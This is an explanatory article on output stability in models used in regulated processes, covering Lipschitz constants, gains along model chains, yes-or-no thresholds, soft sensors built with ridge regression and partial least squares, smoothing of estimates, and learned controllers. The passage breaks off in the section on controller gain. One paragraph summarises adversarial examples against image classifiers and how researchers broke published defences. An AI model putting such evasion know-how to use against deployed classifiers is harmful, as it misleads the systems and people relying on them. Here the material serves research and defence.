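# Stability of model outputs under small input changes, and why it matters for interpretability and control in regulated processes

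## What output stability is and how it is measured

Output stability is the property that small changes in a model's input cause only small changes in its output. The model may be a formula that estimates the octane number of petrol from temperatures and pressures, a neural network that moves a valve, a scorecard that sorts loan applications, or a language model that answers a patient's question. All of these models receive inputs with errors that ought not to matter, such as thermometer noise, rounding errors and typos. An unstable model may give a different answer because of them.

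The term "regulated process" has two senses, and both matter here. In law, it means an activity that an authority supervises under rules, such as lending or the manufacture of medicines. In control engineering, it means a physical process that a controller holds at a target, as a thermostat holds a room at 20 degrees. Some processes fit both senses, such as a reactor in a drug factory, where a controller regulates the temperature and an authority carries out occasional inspections.

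Engineers want stable outputs because other equipment acts on them. Kwak and Hwang point out in *Enhancing Control Policy Smoothness by Aligning Actions with Predictions from Preceding States* (2026) that controllers that learn by trial and error often respond too strongly to tiny changes in the measured state, and that the resulting oscillation wears out components and can become a safety problem. Supervisors need stable outputs because they cannot test a model on every input it may receive. They have to base approval on a sample, which is informative about the remaining inputs only if the output does not change sharply between the tested ones.

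### Gain and the Lipschitz constant

A perturbation is a small change in an input that should not alter the right answer much, such as sensor noise, rounding or a typing error. The gain is the size of the output change divided by the size of the input change that caused it. If a temperature reading rises by 0.2 degrees and the model's estimate of product purity rises by 0.6 points, the gain is 3 points per degree.

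That gain belongs to one pair of inputs. To describe the model as a whole one needs an upper limit on the gain, which mathematicians call a Lipschitz constant, after the nineteenth-century German mathematician Rudolf Lipschitz. A function f has Lipschitz constant L if, for every two inputs x and y,

|f(x) − f(y)| ≤ L|x − y|.

The left side is the distance between the two outputs, and the right side is L times the distance between the two inputs. A straight line with slope 3 has L = 3. The curve x² has slope 2 at x = 1 and slope 20 at x = 10, so L depends on the range of inputs. L = 20 works for every pair of inputs between 0 and 10, and an L slightly above 2 is enough in a small neighbourhood of 1. No L works over all numbers, because the curve keeps getting steeper. A global Lipschitz constant holds for all inputs, and a local one holds for inputs near a given point or within a given region.

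Any number larger than a valid L is also valid, so it matters whether a stated constant is the smallest possible. For a smooth function on an unbroken range, the smallest L is the steepest slope, as Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan explain in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), a review of the field. They also correct some published values. Earlier work used a constant of 1 for the logistic function, the S-shaped curve that converts a score into a probability. That is a valid upper limit, but it is four times the function's steepest slope, which is ¼.

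Some widely used models have no global constant. Luo and colleagues discuss self-attention, the component of language models that lets each word's internal representation draw on the other words in the text. Its possible gain grows with the length of the text and the size of the numbers that represent it, so no single L covers all inputs, although a local constant exists within any bounded region. Even where a global constant exists, it may be a poor guide to a particular region. Kwak and Hwang note that imposing one limit on a controller everywhere can keep it from reaching the best solution, because some regions need a stronger response than others.

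The International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission use slightly different language. Their standard on proving the robustness of neural networks (ISO/IEC, 2023) defines stability as the extent to which the output stays the same when the inputs change, and sensitivity as the extent to which it varies. A draft of the next part of the same series uses the phrase "invariant output under specified perturbations". Taken literally, this is stricter than the definition above, because an estimate that changes in the fourth decimal place is not invariant. The strict reading suits a label such as "car" or "aeroplane", but it is too strict to be useful for a temperature or a dose, where it makes more sense to limit the variation.

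The word "specified" is important in the draft's definition because a claim of stability is incomplete until it names the perturbations and the inputs it covers. In the 2023 standard's example of a local claim, a network labels one photograph a car and gives the same label to every rotation of that photograph by up to 5 degrees. Even if this claim is true, the network may not be stable on other photographs.

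### Worst case, average and units

A Lipschitz constant is the largest ratio of output change to input change between any two inputs, and the average slope can be much lower. For example, if a model's output has a slope of 0.1 over 99 percent of its input range and 50 over the remaining 1 percent, the average slope is about 0.6, but the Lipschitz constant is 50. A tester who measures the slope at 100 random inputs has a 37 percent chance of missing the steep part.

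Whether the average or the worst-case slope is more relevant depends on the use. The average is useful for estimating wear on a valve, because wear accumulates over millions of ordinary readings. A guarantee that no patient's dose will jump must be based on the worst case. Khromov and Singh (2023), in *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks*, warn that the average slope can be far below even the largest slope in the training data, so the average alone cannot support a claim about the Lipschitz constant.

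Their own measurements are more encouraging about the largest observed slope. They trained a small network to sort points in a square into three classes. The steepest slope at any training point was about 136, and it rose only to about 144 when they sampled a million points across the whole square. This seems to be because the network was steepest near the boundaries between classes, and some training points lay close to those boundaries. Such a brute-force check is feasible with two inputs but not with a thousand, so the largest slope found in a network that size remains a lower limit on the true constant.

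Gains also have units. The same model's estimate can be said to move by 4 points per degree Celsius or by about 2.2 points per degree Fahrenheit. An L of 2 for one model and an L of 4 for another can therefore be compared only if both use the same scales. ISO/IEC also require that the two networks perform the same task, on the same domain of inputs, against the same criterion.

With several inputs, measuring |x − y| also requires choosing how to combine the individual changes into one number. Wu, Wicker and colleagues (2018), in *A Game-Based Approximate Verification of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees*, use the standard options, which are the sum of the sizes of the changes, the straight-line (Euclidean) distance, and the size of the largest single change. If three sensors are each off by 0.1, these measures give 0.3, about 0.17 and 0.1, so the gain calculated for the same disturbance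 depends on the measure used.

The choice of distance measure can hide how far an output may move. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) uses small networks with a Lipschitz constant of 1 in Euclidean distance, so the output can move by up to the Euclidean size of the input error. If each of k inputs is off by 0.1, that size is 0.1√k, which is 0.2 for four inputs and would be 1.0 for a hundred. With a hundred inputs, the output could therefore move by ten times the error of any single sensor, even though the constant is still 1.

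When the inputs are of different kinds, measuring the size of a change also requires deciding how many degrees count as much as one bar of pressure. *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates* (2024) gives each input a weight before adding up the changes, as part of a method for obtaining tighter Lipschitz constants. In a plant, a reasonable weight would be one divided by the sensor's normal noise, so that a distance of 1 means an ordinary amount of noise. This approach is hard to apply to text because similarity in wording is a poor guide to similarity in meaning. "Now" and "not" differ by only one letter, and two paragraphs with hardly a word in common can express the same question.

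### What output stability is not

Stability does not measure accuracy. A model that returns 7 for every input has a Lipschitz constant of zero, so it is perfectly stable but useless. Khromov and Singh make the same point about any network whose constant is close to zero over the entire input range. Similarly, a thermometer that always reads five degrees too high is as stable as a good one. Low gain is also not always desirable. When a chemist neutralises a strong acid with a strong base, a single drop near the end can move the pH by several units, and a model that smooths out this change is wrong where it matters. The software vendor DataRobot, in *Robustness and Stability as Dimensions of Trusted AI*, makes an exception for recognised hard thresholds at which behaviour should change. ISO/IEC advise against stability criteria for chaotic systems, in which tiny differences grow into large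 ones, except to compare two networks.

Determinism is the property that identical inputs always give identical outputs. DataRobot treats it as the special case in which the disturbance is zero, and that is a fair way to see how little it promises. The hash functions that protect stored passwords are completely deterministic, and a change of one letter scrambles the whole output, as their designers intended. In the other direction, a model that adds a random error of 0.001 to a smooth estimate is not deterministic, yet for most purposes its output is stable enough. (Models can fail to repeat themselves for several reasons, from deliberate random sampling to the order in which a chip adds numbers.)

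Drift is a lasting change in the inputs, or in their relation to the outcome, after a model is built. For example, if a catalyst ages, temperatures that used to indicate 98 percent purity might now indicate 95 percent. The model's curve is as smooth as before, but its estimates are wrong. A low gain doesn't prevent this error and can delay its discovery, because the output moves too little to prompt a check.

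A smooth controller does not guarantee closed-loop stability, which means that a process and its controller, acting on each other, settle down after a disturbance. For example, a controller whose output never changes has a gain of zero, but it cannot keep a broom balanced on end. In *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks*, Wei, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami (2026) train a controller with a fixed Lipschitz limit, together with a Lyapunov function, a quantity resembling energy that must keep falling until the system is close to its target. The Lipschitz limit does not establish that this quantity falls. They need a separate algorithm to check this over the whole region, and the limit makes the check faster.

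Stability can also describe the learning algorithm, meaning how much the model itself changes when it is retrained on new data. This differs from output stability, which compares one model's answers to two inputs. The old and new models can each respond smoothly to input changes and still disagree about the same patient. *Towards Stable Machine Learning Model Retraining via Slowly Varying Sequences* (Bertsimas, Digalakis and colleagues, 2024) presents a method for choosing successive models so that each stays close to its predecessor, for example in its coefficients or in the importance it gives to each input. On average, the method improved retraining stability by 30 percent with a 2 percent loss of predictive power. The result matters to doctors who have to trust an updated model, but it does not bound how much any single version's output changes for a given change in input.

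### How stability extends the reach of tests

Suppose a model has one input, which runs from 0 to 1, and somebody has proved that L is 4. A tester tries eleven inputs: 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. Any other input in the range is at most 0.05 from a tested one, so its output is within 4 × 0.05 = 0.2 of a measured output. The eleven tests therefore limit the output across the whole range. Without L, they would show only what the model does at the tested inputs, and the output could still spike between 0.3 and 0.4.

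Wu and colleagues use this argument to search for dangerous inputs to image classifiers. They lay a grid over the possible inputs, test the grid points, and use the Lipschitz constant to bound how much the output can change between them. *Global Robustness Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees* (2018) contains the general theorem, in which every possible input lies within half a grid step of a tested one in each dimension.

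The theorem holds for any number of inputs, but the number of tests soon becomes impractical. Ten inputs with eleven values each make 11¹⁰ combinations, about 26 billion, which take some seven hours to run at a million tests per second. That is still feasible, but the guarantee is weaker. In the middle of a grid cell, all ten inputs differ by 0.05 from the nearest test, so the Euclidean distance to it is 0.05√10, or about 0.16. With L = 4 in that measure, the output may differ by 0.63. Getting back to 0.2 requires 33 values for each input, which makes about 1.5 million billion tests, or nearly fifty years at the same speed.

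The grid argument is therefore practical only for models with a few inputs. For larger models, it mainly illustrates how knowing the constant L helps a tester who can only sample, and how much more sampling is needed when the assumed constant is too large. A tester who has to assume L = 400 instead of L = 4 needs a grid 100 times finer in every direction.

Testing alone cannot establish L. As *Concolic Testing for Deep Neural Networks* (2018) observes, two inputs are enough to refute a claimed value if their outputs lie too far apart. No number of well-behaved pairs can confirm it, which is why ISO/IEC insist that a stability criterion hold throughout a domain, "not just for a specific set of examples". Calculating the smallest L for a neural network is NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently for every large network. Analysts instead prove upper limits on L, using methods described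 in a later section, and the quality of those limits varies enormously.

### Gains along a chain of models

Models are rarely used alone. A plant may correct a sensor reading with one model, estimate a product property from it with a second, and pass the estimate to a controller. If these three stages have Lipschitz constants of 3, 2 and 5, an error of size d in the reading becomes at most 3d after the first stage, 6d after the second and 30d after the third. In general, the Lipschitz constant of a chain is at most the product of its stages' constants, provided that each stage's input is measured in the same units as the previous stage's output.

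Luo and colleagues prove a rule for networks that branch and rejoin by addition. The constants along each path from input to output are multiplied, and the products are added. If the same faulty thermometer feeds two models and the controller sums their results, its error reaches the controller through both. Each team may have found its own model acceptable, but the plant as a whole has not been checked until someone combines the constants this way.

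The product of the stages' constants is an upper limit on the chain's gain, and often much too high. The chain reaches it only if the worst case of every stage occurs for the same input, and each stage changes its output in the direction to which the next is most sensitive. Suppose a first stage turns a number x into the pair (3x, 0.1x), and a second stage adds 0.1 times the first member of the pair to 5 times the second. Their constants in Euclidean distance are about 3 and 5, so the upper limit is about 15. The actual gain is 0.3 + 0.5 = 0.8, because the first stage mostly changes the member of the pair to which the second stage is less sensitive.

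A neural network is itself a chain of layers, so the problem also arises inside a single model. In *ECLipsE-Gen-Local*, Xu and Sivaranjani (2025) examined a network with 30 layers and five inputs. Multiplying the constants of the layers gave a limit of about 30 billion on the slope, which is the result if each layer contributes a factor of only 2.2. That limit covers all inputs. At the single point they tested, the actual slope was 0.0015. Their algorithm calculates proven limits for a region around the point, and as the region shrinks, these limits fall by many orders of magnitude until they nearly match the measured slope. Khromov and Singh found an even wider gap in ResNet50, a standard image classifier, where the product of the layer constants exceeded the largest slope they found by about 40 orders of magnitude.

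A figure of 30 billion in a validation file therefore means only that the calculation failed to show that the model is stable, not that the model is wildly unstable. The small measured slope can't replace a limit either, because it guarantees nothing even a short distance from the point where it was measured. The useful figure for a regulator is a proven local limit over the inputs that the process can actually produce, which requires analysing the whole chain together.

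### Why decisions must jump

Many models in regulated processes produce a yes-or-no output, such as whether a bank should grant a loan or a factory should release a batch. No model design can make such outputs stable at every input.

If scores can take any value, a rule that refuses a score of 600 and accepts a score of 700 must give opposite answers to some scores that are arbitrarily close together. Whatever the rule decides at 650, one half of the range still has a refusal at one end and an acceptance at the other, and the same is true each time that half is halved again. After twenty halvings, the two ends are less than 0.0001 apart. If acceptance counts as 1 and refusal as 0, the gain between them is above 10,000, and further halving raises it without limit. With many inputs, the same argument applies along any unbroken path from a refused case to an accepted one. The gain stays bounded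 only if the rule gives the same answer everywhere on the path. If scores are whole numbers, the gain is finite, but two applicants one point apart, such as at 649 and 650, still get different decisions.

Leslie Lamport's *Buridan's Principle* (2016), an essay from 1984, argues that a physical device cannot always make a yes-or-no decision about a continuously varying input by a fixed deadline. The device moves continuously from state to state and cannot jump, so whatever the deadline, it will need longer for some inputs. Digital models work with discrete numbers, but the same limit applies to the circuit that converted a voltage into those numbers.

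Designers can decide where the jump lies and how many cases come near it. Most decisions depend on a score that varies smoothly, and they switch when that score crosses a threshold. If the score has a Lipschitz constant L of 4 and an applicant's score is 0.3 above the threshold, no perturbation smaller than 0.3 / 4 = 0.075 can reverse the outcome. Dividing the score's distance from the threshold by L therefore gives a safety margin for each case. Xu and Sivaranjani do this for a network that reads handwritten digits, using the lead of the winning digit over the runner-up. For the same cases, their local constants gave safe distances that were on average 6.14 times as large as those from the product limit for the whole network, because the local constants are tighter.

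An institution can also send cases near the threshold to a human reviewer. This replaces one jump with two, from refusal to review and from review to acceptance, but each does less harm than the original. Or it could decide these cases at random, with a probability of acceptance that rises smoothly with the score. That probability is then stable, but the decision is no longer deterministic, so an applicant who submits the same form twice may get different answers. Most regulators would like this even less than the original jump.

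### Adversarial examples

The best-known failures of output stability are deliberate. In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues reported that they could make image classifiers give wrong labels by altering pictures too slightly for people to notice. Researchers call such inputs adversarial examples. In one from Wu and colleagues, a network's reading of a traffic sign changes from "go right or straight" to "go left or straight" after a change of Euclidean size 0.88, about as much as moving one colour value of one pixel through 88 percent of its range. Defences have a poor record. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) recounts how Carlini and Wagner evaded ten detection methods, how Athalye and colleagues got round seven of nine defences from one 2018 conference, and how Tramèr and colleagues then broke all thirteen later defences they examined. Adversarial training, which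 teaches a model with attacked examples, has held up better, but it becomes harder with larger models and does not carry over to other kinds of attack. It also lowers accuracy. In *VanillaBench* (2026), the ten most robust models on each image benchmark scored 4.6 to 15.1 percentage points below the median ordinary model on unaltered pictures. As of May 2026 no defence combined practical robustness, proofs and the ability to work at scale. These results probably overstate the danger for a refinery, because sensor noise is not chosen to exploit a model's weaknesses. They are more relevant to lending, where an applicant who can adjust a form and resubmit it is much closer to the attacker in these experiments.

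## Soft sensors in refineries and chemical plants: estimates from noisy, overlapping measurements

Refineries and chemical plants sell products according to properties that are hard to measure continuously, such as the flash point of diesel or the butane content of propane. A laboratory may report such a property once a day. An analyser mounted on the pipe measures it more often, but is expensive and can be slow. A soft sensor is a model that estimates the property between these measurements, using temperatures, pressures and flows that ordinary instruments measure all the time.

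Kano and Ogawa's *The State of the Art in Advanced Chemical Process Control in Japan* describes an ethylene plant at Oita that recorded operating data every hour but usually analysed the aromatic content of one product only once a day. The control system had to keep that content within a limit, and without a current value the plant had to run well clear of it, which was safe but inefficient.

Operators read the soft sensor's estimate on a screen and adjust the plant. Often a controller also acts on the estimate directly, so an error can move a valve before anyone has seen it. But a soft sensor can also shorten the measurement delay, which allows tighter control. In an example from King's *Practical Process Control Part 20*, halving the delay cuts substandard product by 25 percent.

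Most of these models are simple. Kano and Ogawa's 2009 survey of Japanese companies counted 439 soft sensors, 331 of them on distillation columns. Of the 439, 293 used ordinary multiple regression, 93 used partial least squares (explained below), and three used neural networks. The mix has probably shifted since. A linear formula has the same gain everywhere, so its stability depends only on the size of its coefficients.

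### Two thermometers and one temperature

The inputs to a soft sensor overlap because one physical process drives them all. A distillation column is a tower of stacked trays that separates liquids by boiling point. When the column warms up, neighbouring trays warm up together. A change in the flow into a vessel soon changes the flows out of it, so twenty-four instruments may provide far fewer than twenty-four independent pieces of information.

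Suppose two thermometers, a and b, nearly always read the same, and the property of interest equals their common reading. The formulas 0.5a + 0.5b and 50a − 49b then both give the right answer. If both thermometers read 80, for example, the second formula gives 4,000 − 3,920 = 80. As long as the thermometers agree, the two formulas fit past data equally well. But if thermometer a reads 0.1 too high, the first estimate rises by 0.05 and the second by 5.

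Rewriting the unstable formula shows where the extra gain comes from:

50a − 49b = 0.5a + 0.5b + 49.5(a − b).

Both formulas respond identically when the thermometers move together. They differ only when the thermometers disagree, because 50a − 49b multiplies the disagreement by 49.5. Past data contain hardly any disagreement, so they barely constrain that multiplier. Ordinary least squares, which chooses the coefficients with the smallest sum of squared errors on past data, may still produce a huge multiplier because it happens to fit a little noise in the records.

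The Lipschitz constant of a linear formula, in Euclidean distance, is the square root of the sum of its squared coefficients. It is about 70 for 50a − 49b and about 0.7 for 0.5a + 0.5b. If each thermometer has independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, the noise in the estimates has standard deviations of about 7 and 0.07, respectively.

Hoerl and Kennard (1970) showed in *Ridge Regression* that the expected squared error of the coefficients is the noise variance times the sum of 1/λ, where the λs (eigenvalues) measure how much the inputs vary in each independent direction. For two inputs with correlation r, λ is 1 + r for moving together and 1 − r for moving in opposite directions. The sum is 1/1 + 1/1 = 2 for uncorrelated inputs, and 1/1.999 + 1/0.001, or about 1,000, for a correlation of 0.999. With the same noise, the expected squared error is therefore about 500 times as large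 for the correlated inputs.

### Ridge regression and partial least squares

Ridge regression, which Hoerl and Kennard proposed as a remedy, adds a penalty to the quantity that least squares minimises:

sum of squared errors + k × sum of squared coefficients.

The analyst chooses k. When 50a − 49b and 0.5a + 0.5b fit equally well, even a tiny k makes ridge regression prefer the second, because its squared coefficients add up to 0.5 rather than 4,901. Hoerl and Kennard show that ridge regression finds the coefficients with the smallest sum of squares for any given quality of fit. It therefore also finds the linear formula with the smallest Lipschitz constant at that quality of fit, provided that distances use the same scaled inputs as the regression.

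The ridge penalty multiplies the least squares response in each direction by λ/(λ + k), so it shrinks the response most where λ is smallest. With a correlation of 0.999 and k = 0.01, ridge regression keeps 99.5 percent of the response to the measurements moving together, but only 9 percent of the response to differences between them.

Increasing k also increases the bias of the coefficients. Hoerl and Kennard prove that some positive k always reduces their total expected squared error, but the best value depends on the true coefficients, which are unknown. Columbia Public Health's *Ridge Regression* notes that statisticians have not agreed on the best way to estimate it. One traditional criterion is to choose a k at which coefficients with the wrong sign have switched to the right one, which requires the analyst to know the right signs from the physics.

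Partial least squares gives a similar result by a different method. It builds a weighted sum of the inputs, with the most weight on those that vary most closely with the target, and fits the target to that sum. It can then build further sums from what remains, until the analyst decides to stop. Thermometers a and b vary with the target about equally closely, so the first sum is close to a + b and the resulting formula is close to 0.5a + 0.5b. The difference a − b can enter only through the second sum. An analyst who adds every possible sum gets the ordinary least squares formula again, including any multiplier of 49.5. *Development of inferential process models using PLS* recommends the method for plants with many highly correlated measurements, and Kano and Ogawa attribute its popularity in industry to the same overlap.

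### Reading coefficients as causes

An engineer who takes 50a − 49b as a description of the plant would conclude that one degree of warming at point a raises the property by 50 and one degree at point b lowers it by 49. Nobody can check this, because the two places warm up together. Next month's data might give −30a + 31b, which fits just as well and reverses both conclusions. Hoerl and Kennard, one of whom worked at the chemical company DuPont, complained that least squares coefficients often make no sense in terms of a plant's physics and chemistry. They called warning users not to read off the effect of a single input "a useless caution in practice".

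Ridge regression makes the coefficients repeatable but not causal. The coefficients in 0.5a + 0.5b are equal because the penalty splits the weight evenly between inputs that are indistinguishable in the data. The formula would be the same even if only the temperature at a affected the product.

But coefficients with opposite signs can have a physical explanation. King, in *Practical Process Control Part 23*, describes a column that separates propane from butane, with thermometers on trays 15 and 17. Their readings lay almost on a straight line, apart from two points that an engineer might have discarded as outliers. When King used both temperatures to estimate the butane left in the propane, one coefficient came out negative. He rewrote the formula in terms of the temperature difference and found a physical reason for the sign. A larger difference means the column is separating the two products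 better, so less butane remains in the propane.

A strong ridge penalty would have suppressed most of that response, and deleting the supposed outliers might have removed the evidence for it. Before choosing a penalty, it seems wiser to check whether the two instruments disagree by more than their noise and whether the disagreement has a physical meaning. It had one in King's column, but a disagreement between two thermometers in the same pipe would more likely mean that one is faulty.

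### Stability under changing conditions

Much of the research on soft sensors uses "stability" for a different property. *Comprehensive Analysis on Machine Learning Approaches for Interpretable and Stable Soft Sensors*, a 2025 review by Cao, Wang and colleagues, first describes stability as consistent predictions under "minor perturbations or changes in the data". But the formula that follows measures how much the model's typical error varies across operating conditions. The review then introduces a third idea, uniform stability, which limits how much the error on any input can change when one training sample is replaced.

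It also states that the limit in the third idea bounds the variation in the second, which cannot be right in general. A learning method that outputs 7 whatever its training data does not change when a training sample changes, so its limit is zero. Its error still varies between a condition in which the true value is 7 and one in which it is 9. Neither quantity bounds the gain. A soft sensor can have the same typical error in every condition while its estimates jitter from minute to minute.

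In their review, Cao and colleagues describe a trade-off between simple formulas, which are easy to understand but may fail when conditions change, and complex models, which handle such changes better but are opaque. They suggest that interpretability may take precedence in heavily regulated industries such as pharmaceuticals, even if the model needs more frequent recalibration. The trade-off is much weaker for small perturbations. For example, the formula 0.5a + 0.5b is both more stable and easier to read than 50a − 49b.

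The review's main remedy for changing conditions is to use only inputs that cause the target to change, because causal links should hold even when other correlations break. In its example, predicting diesel flash point at the Parkland refinery in Canada, causal tests reduced 24 inputs to nine. A model trained on the first 4,800 samples stayed accurate on two test sets of 600 samples each from distinctly different operating conditions. The review gives no result for a model with all 24 inputs, so it is hard to tell how much the causal selection contributed. The chosen model averages many decision trees, so its output changes in steps. It therefore has no finite Lipschitz constant, although averaging usually keeps the steps small.

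*Stable Learning for Trustworthy Modeling in Industrial Processes With Small Samples* (Cao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a controlled experiment and shares four authors with the review. It defines stability as consistent predictive performance under changing or unknown operating conditions, which means resistance to drift rather than to sensor noise.

Their method does start from the problem of overlapping inputs, though. A reading with no causal link to the target can still predict it as long as that reading moves together with one that does have a causal link. The prediction fails when a new operating condition stops the two from moving together. To reduce this overlap, the method weights the training samples unequally. It shuffles each input separately to make a scrambled copy of the data, then trains a classifier to distinguish real samples from scrambled ones. Real samples that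 resemble scrambled ones get more weight. With two thermometers, these would be the samples where a and b disagreed. A weighted least squares fit then produces a linear formula.

Such moments are rare, so the dataset is small and the resulting weights are unreliable. The team therefore generates virtual samples. It maps the real samples into a few dimensions, interpolates between neighbours, and uses models trained on the real data to turn each new point into a full set of plant readings with an estimated target value.

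The first test used the Tennessee Eastman process, a standard benchmark that simulates a chemical plant. The models had 33 inputs and 300 training samples, and estimated the concentration of one component in a gas stream during normal operation and under various faults. The table gives the error averaged over these conditions, and R², the share of the variation that the model explains. In both rows with virtual samples, the models used 5,000 of them.

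| Method | Average error | Average R² |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary least squares | 2.66 | 0.45 |
| Reweighting alone | 3.52 | 0.35 |
| Virtual samples alone | 1.59 | 0.56 |
| Virtual samples and reweighting | 1.39 | 0.57 |

The full method reduced the error by 47.8 percent compared with ordinary least squares and by 12.5 percent compared with virtual samples alone, so most of the improvement came from the virtual samples. Reweighting increased the error when used alone and when the team added only 500 or 2,000 virtual samples. The 47.8 percent figure is flattering because ordinary least squares suffers most from overlapping inputs. Ridge regression or partial least squares would have been a more informative baseline, but the comparison includes neither.

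The second test is more persuasive because it used data from a working plant and compared the new method with stronger alternatives. The models estimated carbon dioxide emissions from a catalytic cracker, a unit that breaks heavy oil into lighter products such as petrol, at Parkland's refinery in Burnaby. They had 24 inputs, with 300 samples for training and 700 for testing, and the catalyst's activity changed over time. The new method's error was 41.5 percent lower than that of the runner-up, XGBoost, which adds up the outputs of many small decision trees. In the second half of the data, XGBoost's estimates were consistently too high.

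Neither test measures how far the estimate moves when one reading changes slightly, and good results on them don't guarantee this kind of stability, or vice versa. For example, the formula 50a − 49b, where a and b are the readings of two thermometers, stays accurate in any operating condition in which the thermometers agree and the property being estimated still equals their reading. But if one thermometer is off by one degree, the estimate shifts by about 50 degrees.

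### Do operators switch off estimates that jump?

There is little published evidence that operators ignore an estimate that jumps by 5 points when nothing has happened in the plant, although it is easy to imagine them doing so. King writes that his consultancy's audits suggest that plants would make more profit if they removed well over half of their installed soft sensors. He gives no figures, and his complaint is about poor accuracy, not jumps in the estimate. Chemical Processing's *Soft sensors win hard jobs*, a trade article, advises users to check a soft sensor against analyser or laboratory results because its credibility is at stake, but this advice is not evidence of what operators do.

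In Kano and Ogawa's survey of engineers, the most common problem with soft sensors was loss of accuracy as the process changes (29 percent of answers), followed by the burden of collecting data (22 percent). Difficulty in judging reliability accounted for 7 percent, and jumpy estimates were not on the list. Kano and Fujiwara (2013), in *Virtual Sensing Technology in Process Industries*, drew on a later survey and named changes in the process, differences between individual pieces of equipment, and reliability as concerns.

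The closest evidence about operators' behaviour concerns controllers. Kano and Ogawa report that operators at a large chemical plant had adjusted its controllers to respond very weakly, so disturbances easily upset the process and the operators often had to intervene by hand. After engineers retuned 112 control loops in 12 days, the standard deviation fell by 37 percent on average for the controlled quantities and by 28 percent for the quantities the controllers adjust, such as flows. This suggests that operators like equipment that moves little, and that they can take this preference too far, but it does not show that they switch off a soft sensor whose estimate jumps.

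### The cost of smoothing

Heavy smoothing makes an estimate more stable, but the estimate may then react late or stay wrong, and operators may trust it because it looks steady. The risk depends on how the engineer smooths the estimate. Averaging two thermometers reduces noise without any delay, but averaging over time causes delay because the filter cannot at first distinguish a real change from noise.

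Suppose a soft sensor updates every minute with independent noise, and an exponential filter with a time constant of 30 minutes smooths the result. The filter reduces the noise to about one eighth, but after a sudden lasting change in the product, the filtered estimate covers only 63 percent of the change in the first 30 minutes and needs 90 minutes to reach 95 percent. King gives 90 minutes as the typical time that material spends in a hydrotreater, a unit that removes sulphur from diesel. A soft sensor based on reactor conditions is useful there because it can show a change well before an analyser on the product does, but the filter's delay would remove much of that lead time.

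An estimate can also be wrong for weeks. At the Oita plant, engineers tested a soft sensor that updated its coefficients after each daily laboratory result. Despite these updates, its estimates remained offset from the measurements after compressor pressure changed around day 100. Another soft sensor built a new model for each estimate from past samples in which the variables were related in a similar way. This reduced the typical error from 1.33 to 0.90. Kano and Ogawa do not report whether its estimates jumped more than the first sensor's, which could happen because similar inputs can lead to different models.

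Many plants instead leave the coefficients alone and shift the whole estimate towards each laboratory result. Quelhas and Pinto analysed this practice for a refinery column in *Soft sensor models*. Shifting by the full difference between the estimate and the laboratory result removes the average error but doubles the variance of the error, because the random error at the time of each laboratory sample carries over into later estimates. Shifting by a fraction w of the difference multiplies the variance by 1 + w² and leaves a share 1 − w of the average error. They suggest w = ½ when average error and variance matter equally, which raises the variance by 25 percent and leaves half of the average error.

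King, in *Practical Process Control Part 22*, thinks the usual cautious way of correcting estimates against laboratory samples is flawed. Plants often correct 35 percent of the remaining discrepancy after each sample. Every random laboratory error then affects the estimate, yet after six samples the plant has made only 92 percent of a correction it needed. King prefers to keep a running total of the discrepancies. Random errors roughly cancel, so a graph of the total stays level, but a lasting error gives it a steady slope. The engineer corrects the estimate only when a slope appears, and then by the amount of the slope. This avoids much of the compromise between ignoring isolated laboratory errors and correcting lasting ones.

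In *Practical Process Control Part 21*, King uses a performance index to detect estimates that look steady but don't track the property. The index is 1 minus the ratio of the error variance to the property's variance. A perfect estimate scores 1, and one that always shows the correct average scores 0, however steady it is. If the index is below 0, a controller that follows the estimate makes the product worse, and King would switch it off. He wants an index of at least 0.85 for useful control. The common version of R², based on correlation, can be completely unaffected by a wrong gain. In one of his examples, doubling the coefficient leaves R² at 0.75 but lowers the index from 0.75 to −2.57.

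Operators need a warning sooner than a laboratory can provide one, and overlapping measurements can supply it. An article in Chemical Processing describes running several models with different inputs, so that their disagreement indicates how uncertain the estimate is and another model can take over when an instrument fails. With two thermometers, one model would use reading a and the other reading b. The operator would see the average of the two estimates, and an alarm would sound when they differed by more than noise can explain, so the operator would know to check the thermometers. With the formula 50a − 49b, the same difference between a and b would instead cause an error of 5 points.

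## Learned controllers: how strongly should an action respond to a measurement?

When a controller acts on an estimate, errors in the estimate affect the process itself. In a feedback loop, a sensor measures the process, a controller turns the measurement into a command, and an actuator such as a valve or motor carries it out. This changes the process, and therefore the next measurement. One bad reading can thus affect many later commands, because the controller keeps responding to the disturbance its first response caused.

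Noise also keeps the actuator moving when the process needs no correction. A valve that shifts by 1 percent of its range every second travels the equivalent of a full opening in 100 seconds. *Improving Building Energy Efficiency with an Indoor Environmental World Model* (2026) lists valves, dampers and variable-speed equipment among the parts that such rapid adjustments wear out early.

Reinforcement learning often produces such jittery controllers. Its training algorithm tries out commands, usually in a simulator, and adjusts the controller to increase a numerical reward. Unless the reward includes a penalty for moving a valve, a controller that jerks the valve back and forth can score as well as one that moves it gently. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) lists the closed-loop guarantees of reinforcement learning without a process model as "none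 intrinsic".

### Too weak and too strong

Let x be the distance of a process from its target, and suppose that x grows by 10 percent per step if nobody intervenes. A controller measures x with some noise and issues a command u in proportion to the reading:

x(next) = 1.1x + u, with u = −K(x + noise).

K is the controller's gain. Substituting for u gives

x(next) = (1.1 − K)x − K × noise.

Without noise, x shrinks at each step only if 1.1 − K lies between −1 and 1, so the loop settles only for K between 0.1 and 2.1. At K = 0.05 the correction is too weak, and x grows by 5 percent per step. At K = 2.2 each correction overshoots and leaves x on the other side of the target, 10 percent further away than before.

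The table compares four gains at which the loop settles. The third column assumes noise that is independent from step to step. The last column shows how far x settles from the target if something pushes it up by 1 at every step.

| K | Actuator movement from noise of 0.5 | Spread of x, as a multiple of the noise's spread | Offset under a steady push of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.11 | 0.055 | 0.78 | 100 |
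| 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.46 | 10 |
| 1.1 | 0.55 | 1.1 | 1 |
| 2.0 | 1.0 | 4.6 | 0.53 |

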